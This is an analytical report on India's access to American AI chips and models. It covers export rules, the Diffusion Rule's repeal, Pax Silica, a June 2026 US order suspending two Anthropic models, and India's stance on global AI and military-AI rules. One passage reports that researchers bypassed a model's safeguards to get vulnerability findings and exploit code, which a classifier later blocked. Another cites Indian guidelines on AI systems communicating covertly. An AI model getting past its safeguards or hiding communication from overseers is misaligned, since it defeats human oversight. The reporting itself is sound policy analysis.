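But most of that total depended on Washington's goodwill. The guidelines for national operators in middle-tier countries called for an arrangement between the two governments, and BIS could revoke an operator's approval if either government ended it. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, judged that no Indian company was likely to be approved without such an arrangement. They expected Washington to ask for assurances on cybersecurity and foreign policy.

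The operators had other heavy obligations. They had to meet security standards that the American government uses for its own sensitive data, report their chips to BIS twice a year, and stop relying on Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese network equipment. National operators also had to hand over lists of their customers. Large American cloud companies already followed many of these security practices, so Indian competitors would have had more to change.

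Under the rule, an approved operator needed permission from BIS to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a country outside the top tier. CSIS put that threshold at about ten times the computation used to train models such as GPT-4. Indian companies could still have built smaller models, adapted larger ones within limits and used American models over the internet.

BIS would also refuse by default any request to send the weights of such a model to an Indian company, unless the developer had published them. An American company that met the security rules could store the same weights in its own data centre in India, so the most capable models could have run there, but under foreign control.

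### Did India need more chips than the rule allowed?

The Indian government's plans fitted within the cap. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private data centres. In January 2025 it aimed to provide 10,000 to 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most often used for AI. By late 2025 it had brought together about 38,000.

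If all those GPUs had been H100s licensed under the rule, they would have used 76 per cent of the cap. The true share would have been smaller, because many were less powerful and the cap did not count chips shipped before 2025.

Private plans were much bigger. CSIS estimated that companies planned about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in India. Separately, Reliance Industries, the conglomerate controlled by Mukesh Ambani, had announced a 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, costing $20 billion to $30 billion. If an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the campus could run 2 million of them, 40 times the country cap and six times what one national operator could have held in 2027. Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity, so the gap in computing power would have been wider.

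Analysts disagreed about the harm to India because they measured the limits against different things. CSIS looked at planned data centres and ranked India as the second-hardest-hit country after Malaysia, though it thought that India's reliance on large American cloud companies would reduce the harm. The Takshashila Institution looked at existing demand and concluded that India could have got all the chips it wanted for the next few years. Takshashila's estimate is the better guide to 2025 and 2026, since Reliance could not have filled 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in that time. But investors choose sites years ahead, and BIS had set no allowances beyond 2027.

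Indian industry took a similar view at the time. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little short-term effect but warned that data centres needing several hundred thousand chips could face delays. The government did not slow its own purchases. On 30 January, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced that the AI mission had secured offers of 18,693 GPUs, above its original target of 10,000.

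Sahu and Rao advised New Delhi to work within the American system by seeking approval for national operators and negotiating the necessary assurances. They also advised it to explore open chip designs as a long-term alternative in case that system failed.

### A rule that stayed on the books

American companies were due to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Framework from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had complained that the rule would damage American competitiveness without improving security. The department also justified its decision by saying that the rule would have harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. CSIS had thought it more likely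 than not that President Donald Trump would keep and expand the rule.

Takshashila welcomed the decision and wrote that Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed. It questioned whether the Indian government should keep procuring GPUs itself. It also thought that Vaishnaw's recent comments about developing an Indian GPU by 2029 might be a response to American attempts at control. It doubted that India could build such an industry quickly while it relied on foreign software and machinery.

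The rule legally remained in effect for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it. During that period, a company selling a large shipment to India had to rely on a press release rather than the written regulation. BIS reminded exporters that the older controls still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Those controls did not require a licence for India.

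In 2026, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited New Delhi, Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* argued that case-by-case review of licences had replaced the tiers, and that this had hurt India. BIS had lost a fifth of its staff in a year, it had published no criteria for its decisions, and approvals that once took weeks were taking months. The delays affected goods that needed a licence, including some of the defence technology that the two countries hoped to develop together. They do not explain a shortage of AI chips in India, because Indian buyers did not ordinarily need a licence for those.

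Just Security also reported that Indian defence companies were writing software that could run on older or Indian-made chips, to avoid depending on American ones, but it named none of the companies. The motive is plausible, because Washington imposed a cap and dropped it within four months, which gives buyers reason to be unsure what rules will come next.

### Pax Silica and the trade talks

The Trump administration preferred to promote American chips through agreements with friendly governments. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries building AI supply chains that do not depend on China. India was not among the first members, but in January 2026 the new American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the United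 States would invite it. India signed the group's declaration on 20 February, during an international AI summit in New Delhi.

Joining gave India a place in discussions about minerals, chip manufacturing and data centres, but did not entitle it to a set number of chips or rule out future American restrictions on them. Singapore had joined before India, yet the United States imposed a new licence requirement on it in November 2026.

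Chips also came up in trade talks between India and the United States. The two governments had spent months arguing over American tariffs of 50 per cent on Indian goods, among other disputes. In a joint statement in February 2026, they agreed on the outline of an interim trade deal and said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. Since India already faced no cap in practice, the promise on GPUs mainly offered American companies more business. It did suggest that Washington now wanted India as a customer, whereas a year earlier it had been rationing India's supply.

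### Chips for China

Meanwhile, Washington relaxed some of its controls on China, the country they were meant to restrain. In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) the following January put the change into effect. BIS would consider direct exports of such chips to China case by case, but still presume refusal for exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

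By November 2026 the Trump administration had cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese technology companies despite concerns at the Pentagon, according to a House committee cited in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). That is more than five times the Diffusion Rule's cap for India. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in a single quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026).

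Just Security contrasted Trump's offer to China with Rubio's visit to India, where Rubio made no similar offer. China needed special permission to buy an older chip, while India could order newer ones without it. The comparison is still awkward for Washington, which calls India a strategic partner. But China's treatment is useful less as evidence that India was worse off than as evidence that American chip policy can change quickly for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

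### What a shipment to India requires now

On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a trip that included China, BIS issued a rule that tightened the controls again. The rule, which took effect three days later, also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps and the control on model weights. The US government is still willing to restrict models, as its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models showed.

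The new rule restored the older licence requirements for the three country groups and added five countries by name: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted. American-owned data centres in the five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at an American think tank, said the four Asian countries had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026).

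India is not one of the five and still belongs to none of the three groups, so an exporter does not need a licence just because advanced chips are going there. India is therefore better off than Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, which CSIS had listed with it among the countries that the Diffusion Rule would hurt most. However, an Indian company that wants to build a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia now needs a licence for the chips it sends there.

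Some shipments to India still require a licence, chiefly because of who will own or use the chips:

- **Chinese buyers.** The requirement covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS repeated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it applies even if the buyer is located elsewhere.
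- **Data centres with large Chinese customers.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.
- **Restricted organisations and uses.** The Entity List still applies, as do bans on helping weapons programmes.

The second condition is new, and it could affect Indian cloud companies long after they buy chips. An operator that buys chips for Indian customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company may need an American licence for the new use. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so an Indian buyer cannot avoid them by ordering from a factory in Taiwan.

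Suppliers may add their own conditions. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to track the location of their chips (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*, 2026). In 2025, Takshashila had objected to an American bill that would have required chips to have built-in location tracking, arguing that such measures raise fears of surveillance and reduce the autonomy even of countries on good terms with the United States.

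The November rule is interim, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. India's current access depends on its place in the American country groups and on not being on a list of five names. The US government can change either without India's consent.

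## What did India do when Washington cut off two AI models in June 2026?

India's access to American AI models proved less secure than its access to chips. In June 2026, Indian users lost access to two of the world's most capable models for 19 days because of a letter from the US Commerce Department to their developer, Anthropic. Indian officials asked Washington to promise that it would not happen again. They said they got that promise, but the senior American official at the talks did not publicly confirm it.

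### Two months of asking for Mythos

The Indian government had been seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's restricted models, since April. The model, which Anthropic announced that month, could quickly find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access for defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing. ThePrint reported that the first group included no Indian bank, government agency or technology company.

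Indian officials feared that attackers would get such a tool before Indian banks did. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, told bank heads to secure their systems, and soon afterwards called the danger "as big as a threat of war", according to the Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. The government opened talks with Washington and Anthropic.

India also wanted Anthropic to run its Claude models on servers in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*, which cited the news site Moneycontrol. Officials argued that banks, telecom networks and other critical services could not rely on AI hosted abroad, partly because it would fall under foreign jurisdiction. Local hosting might have settled where Indian data went, but it would not have protected India from the June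 order, which applied to foreign users wherever the servers were.

The talks had some success. In early June, India was among the first countries to receive expanded access to Mythos, according to ORF America's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, but Washington issued its cutoff order within days.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners.

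The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

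The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned off both models, its newest, for everyone, Americans included. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An Indian software company could therefore go back to an older Claude model that evening, if its product still worked well enough with one.

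Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to the legal site Lawfare. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation that lets BIS require licences for specific exports.

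It is debatable whether either applies to a hosted model, because the model never leaves the provider's servers. The Harvard Law Review called it an unsettled question whether the provider has exported anything. Anthropic complied with the order, so the episode did not settle the question.

### A security scare that had nothing to do with India

The letter cited national security but gave no details, and the explanation emerged over the following days. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on 13 June that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and hoped to lift the controls quickly, according to *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*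 (2026).

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept little from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can repeat the test. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

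Neither side's account mentions any complaint about India. The order treated Indians the same as British or Japanese users, whose governments are much closer allies of Washington. In 1974 and 1998, by contrast, India's own nuclear tests prompted the restrictions, and Washington could say what it wanted India to do. In June 2026 New Delhi had nothing to offer, because only Anthropic could fix the safeguards.

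The company did so by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners in Glasswing could have Mythos 5, which was the kind of access India had been seeking since April.

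### India's two answers

The first sign of an Indian response came on Monday 15 June. Citing the Economic Times, Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to reduce the harm from any future restrictions. It had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The recommendations would lead either to a larger IndiaAI Mission or to a new scheme. The report relied on an unnamed source and gave no budget.

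India responded publicly ten days later in Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, was leading the Indian delegation to the second Pax Silica summit, which India had joined in February. He told the news agency ANI that India had asked how it could rely on American technology in future, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". The Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

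Krishnan told the South China Morning Post about a more definite promise. He said American officials had mentioned "that access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

India's tone was mild for a government that had spent decades condemning technology denial. Krishnan described the American worry about misuse without disputing it, and noted that Washington was considering a way to review models before release. Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*, also quotes his view that countries should not depend too heavily on any one place or supplier for technology.

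On 30 June, hours before the controls ended, unnamed government sources in New Delhi gave ANI a second briefing. They said the United States was working through an approvals process and wanted some restrictions in place before AI spread widely. They also said the government was supporting Indian models to achieve strategic autonomy (*US-India AI Talks*, 2026). India was thus seeking dependable access to American models while funding alternatives to them.

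### What the Americans said

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, confirmed that the two countries were talking but did not repeat the promise. He told ANI that the discussions were "not quite right for public consumption" and that Washington intended to continue "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*. A gradual release fits Krishnan's account but suggests that Washington meant to keep control of the timing.

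Helberg did not answer questions about Anthropic from The National at the summit, according to its article *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A State Department representative told the newspaper that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

No published text contains the assurance. The obvious place for it was the joint statement that 35 governments signed at the summit. The full text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is less than a page and a half of shared aims. The signatories "intend to work together" to expand access to computing power and to advance "trusted AI models", but they do not commit to keeping a model available once another country's citizens have begun to use it.

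An earlier bilateral statement by India and the United States, from February 2026, has similar language. In the passage printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement India and the US emerging as key strategic partners*, the two governments say they intend to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI". That would help an Indian buyer of chips more than an Indian user of Claude.

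Pax Silica's stated aim, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), is to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. But the group has no binding rules, a common criticism that Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* while defending the group. Four months before the cut-off, American officials had come to New Delhi to offer allies what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies".

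### What is the assurance worth?

Krishnan did not name the officials who gave the assurance. The State Department hosted the summit, but the Commerce Department had issued the order. Kessler told the House committee that letters of this kind do not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, and that the June letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). If the assurance came from the State Department, an official who meant to keep it might still hear about the next cut-off too late to object.

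The two versions of the promise also cover different things. A promise not to withdraw technology "once it is provided" would have protected Indian users of Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, but not an Indian bank still waiting for Mythos 5. The promise about "trusted partners" is broader, but its scope depends on who counts as one. On 26 June, the day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick used the same phrase in the letter that restored Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, it referred there to the organisations listed in an annex. Anthropic described those organisations as American.

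The assurance does not seem legally binding. It was a spoken remark, known publicly only through the official who received it, and it did not change any regulation or the Commerce Department's power to send another letter. A written undertaking from the president would carry more weight because the president can instruct the department, but a later president could withdraw the instruction and Congress could override it by law.

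India has had stronger promises than this. Its nuclear agreement included written fuel assurances, though Washington did not consider them legally binding, and even the Tarapur contract did not stop Congress from changing the terms in 1978. But India then had about two years to adjust, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice. India could also stockpile uranium, which customers cannot do with hosted access.

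More encouragingly, Anthropic's models came back in less than three weeks, while the argument over Tarapur's fuel went on for years. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, by Anthropic's count, so the company had a strong reason to negotiate with the government every day until it could sell the model again. Indian users benefited from that pressure without applying any themselves. They could not count on it if Washington restricted India alone, because Anthropic would then keep most of its customers.

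Future restrictions may also come before anyone abroad has used the model. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. After officials completed the framework in August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, called the result "de facto licensing".

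OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, had already released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to a short list of partners approved by the US government. If Washington holds back a model in this way, India may get it late or not at all, and this would not break the promise that Krishnan described to the South China Morning Post.

### What India has funded since

The largest sum went to chip-making. On 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for the second phase of India's semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is about 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. According to Sahoo (2026), in *Finance Ministry Clears Outlay of Rs 1.25 lakh cr For Semiconductor Mission*, the government had announced the programme in its previous budget, months before Fable 5 existed, so it did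 not begin as a response to the cut-off. The money is for factories, equipment, materials and chip design. It could eventually make India less dependent on imported hardware, but it would not replace a model that a foreign provider had switched off.

The IndiaAI Mission, which dates from 2024, supports Indian models. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. Eight were for small language models, and 12 were for larger ones that handle images or sound as well as text. The government had also approved 9.3 million GPU hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

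The mission's roughly 38,000 GPUs would use up that total, 9.3 million hours, in ten days if they all ran without a break. If every approved hour were on an Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, a fairly typical rate in training, the 237 projects together could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is roughly what OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The developers of the 20 foundation models may have separate allocations. Even so, this much computing could train many useful smaller systems but not a replacement for Fable 5.

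In the first week of July, Indian and Japanese ministries signed a memorandum at the two countries' annual summit that will let Indian researchers use a supercomputer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. In return, India will help relieve Japan's shortage of software engineers, and Tokyo hopes to attract 500 highly skilled Indian AI professionals by 2030. In a newspaper column, *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*, Sahdev (2026) presents the arrangement as India's answer to the American cut-off and argues that a country is harder to shut out when others need it. Sahdev offers no evidence that the cut-off led to the deal, and governments usually prepare summit agreements well in advance.

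The column does not give the amount of computing time, so the practical value of the deal is hard to judge. The deal gives India a second foreign source of computing, though the machine will stay in Japan under Japanese control. Japan has sided with Washington before, in the supercomputer restrictions of the 1980s.

These programmes either began before June or have no proven link to the cut-off. The clearest direct response is the review the government reportedly assigned to NITI Aayog.

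Government purchasing seems to have changed little. On 16 June the state's online buying portal, the Government e-Marketplace, agreed to add translation and voice tools from BHASHINI, the government's language-technology programme, according to *India's GeM and BHASHINI Join Hands to Break Language Barriers* (2026). The tools will help small businesses sell to the state in 22 Indian languages. The agreement contains no instruction for government departments to prefer Indian models or to keep substitutes ready for the foreign ones they use.

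## How does India respond to AI rules it did not help write?

One government acting alone cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, but governments have also been negotiating international texts on AI since 2020. India used to complain that it was excluded when other countries wrote global rules, as Xavier recalls in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. That complaint applies to only two of the seven main efforts to write international rules for AI.

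| Effort | Who led it | India's part |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Canada and France | Founding member, chair in 2024 |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | The G7 governments | Not a G7 member, so no part in drafting |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Britain | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | The council's 46 members, with the EU and 11 other states | Absent from the negotiations |
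| Paris summit, February 2025 | France | Co-chaired and signed |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, for the General Assembly | Joined the consensus |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | India | Chaired and signed |

A country has less influence over a text it signs than over one it drafts, and India was one of many guests at Bletchley. But it helped run three of the seven. Only one of the seven, the Council of Europe convention, is a binding treaty, and India took no part in negotiating it.

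None of the seven was set up to restrain national export controls. The US Commerce Department issued both the AI Diffusion Rule and the June letter under American law, so a larger role in these meetings would not have given India a say in either.

### What New Delhi asks for

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published in November, set out the country's domestic position. The committee that wrote them, appointed by the IT ministry, saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. It preferred to let existing regulators deal with particular uses of AI and to rely on voluntary commitments that the government could make compulsory later. One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution when other things are equal.

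This was a change of emphasis from Bletchley two years earlier, when Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, warned against letting innovation get ahead of regulation, as governments had done with social media.

S. Krishnan, the official who later asked Washington for an assurance about access, wrote in a foreword to the guidelines that a few global players held most of the world's computing power, data and models. The committee's list of AI risks includes disruption caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability and regulatory changes, along with deepfakes and discrimination. So an official Indian text had listed the loss of foreign supply as a risk of AI seven months before the cut-off. The government was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 advanced GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications".

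Prime Minister Narendra Modi has made the same point. In Paris in February 2025, he said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in developing countries, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. Xavier writes that at the New Delhi summit a year later, Modi called for AI to be democratic, accountable and accessible.

India also wants to write some of the rules. The committee proposed a group of international experts to develop global standards for showing whether a person or an AI system made a piece of content. It suggested that India's approach could suit other developing countries and told the government to make AI part of its foreign policy.

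### The New Delhi declaration

The February 2026 summit was India's best chance to turn these requests into an international text. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 supporters of the declaration, made up of 87 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, so winning both American and Chinese support was an achievement.

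The resulting text was very weak. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in fewer than a thousand words. India's main request, wider access to AI, took the form of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The signatories only "take note" of the charter, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing it, and call it "voluntary and non-binding". They also say it should promote access "while respecting national laws", which leaves every country's export controls in place.

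The wording on these points was settled before the summit opened, so India did not lose them in last-minute negotiations. On 10 February, six days before the opening, EU governments received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It already contained the final language on the charter, and the final version differs from it by little more than grammar corrections. India may have asked for more in earlier drafts. The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, but the delay did not change its substance.

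The signatories in New Delhi said little about danger. They agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had concentrated on the most advanced models and on preventing catastrophe, according to India's World's *India’s opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*. AI companies made separate promises at the New Delhi summit, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These were also voluntary, and the first concerned data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

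### Limits on the most advanced models

The Indian government has acknowledged that people might lose control of AI. The guidelines list this among six categories of risk and mention that AI systems might develop covert ways of communicating with one another. The committee proposed human review at critical points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to follow. These measures apply to how an organisation runs a system and would not limit how capable a model could become or how much computing power a developer could use to train it.

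The committee did not suggest an international AI agency either. It advised India to continue its diplomacy through the G20, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Modi did ask for some prohibitions at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, again on how AI is used. He proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight and a ban on using it for deepfakes, crime and terrorism.

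Some Indians outside government want to go further. In a January 2026 report for the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) recommended compulsory national security reports on every AI model that India develops or imports, and a unit within the National Security Council to watch for extreme threats, such as AI-designed pathogens. In the foreword, Pankaj Saran, a former ambassador, noted that more than 120,000 people had signed a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists agree that it is safe. He argued that India could demand responsible behaviour from AI companies because it supplies them with customers, talent and data, but he did not say that India should back the ban.

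Waslekar and colleagues wrote that Indian scholars often see talk of extreme AI risk as a distraction from access, affordability and control of data. They called this argument valid but warned that India could be sidelined if other governments build their rules around managing extreme risks. Being sidelined is a real risk for India, though so far neither the New Delhi declaration nor the June 2026 joint statement on AI has moved toward such rules.

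India relies on voluntary measures for AI but objects to them in nuclear arms control. In the same month as the guidelines, Indian diplomats told the UN that they would not endorse halts to the production of material for bombs because such halts were "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", whereas a treaty would be binding (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster*, 2025). This position also suits India, because it can keep producing the material until there is a treaty. But the objection is a good one, and it applies equally to the access charter and to Washington's spoken assurance of June 2026.

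### Autonomous weapons

Rules on military AI are the closest parallel to the arms control agreements that India spent decades criticising. Governments have to vote on military AI, mostly in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament.

| Year | Subject of the resolution | India's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Against |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Abstained |
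| 2024 | Military AI in general | In favour |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | In favour |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Abstained |
| 2025 | Military AI in general | In favour |

In 2023, India voted against a mild UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The resolution stressed that the problem was urgent and called for the UN secretary-general to collect views and write a report. A UN committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the other votes against came from Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger (United Nations, 2023).

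India objected mainly to the forum. It wants countries to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. A group of government experts has worked on the subject there since 2017, and an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the group for its first two years. When India abstained in 2024, it complained that "parallel mandates and processes" duplicated this work (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024).

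In 2025 the resolution's sponsors called on the expert group to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The committee adopted this version by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). India voted for it and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2025). India went from opposition to support in two years, but the sponsors may have changed their position more than India did. Indian diplomats still insisted that the experts work by consensus and not decide in advance whether the result would be binding.

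Consensus protects India from rules that others might impose, but it also makes any rule unlikely. In November 2026 governments ended a round of UN talks on AI weapons by agreeing to hold more, and left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Big arms producers such as the United States and Russia had resisted a stronger text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Consensus has also worked against India, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires it to admit new members and India's application was blocked.

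India was also cautious at the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. It attended the first two, in The Hague and Seoul, but endorsed neither summit's final document.

India has since become more involved. It voted for the UN's first general resolution on military AI in 2024, and for its successor a year later. Both times it abstained on paragraphs that mentioned human rights law, because it holds that only humanitarian law, the law of war, governs armed conflict. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN gave this reason in *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (2024) and repeated it almost word for word in a 2025 document with the same title. In June 2026 India co-sponsored talks on military AI in Geneva, which the UN's disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea. The Indian ambassador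 said there that people must keep oversight of military AI "throughout the AI lifecycle", NDTV reported.

### AI in nuclear command

In November 2025 the First Committee passed a resolution about the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). The resolution urges governments to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons and to publish policies saying so.

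India's diplomats agreed with the central point, saying that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated this at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. He also described a national framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, according to the state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026).

India still abstained. Its diplomats said that the subject was complex, that governments did not yet agree on the basic concepts and that AI might improve nuclear command systems. They added that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized".

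In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026), who used to work in policy planning at India's foreign ministry, argues that India acted on an older grievance, fearing a norm that did not reflect the security needs of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is plausible, since India has often objected to treaties that impose unequal duties. But India did not mention the treaty or unequal duties when it explained its vote, and any nuclear power might dislike a resolution that asks it to publish its policy on command systems. The remark about stigma has a clearer precedent in India's quarrel with Washington over rocket engines in the 1990s.

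### Voting on export controls, before and after membership

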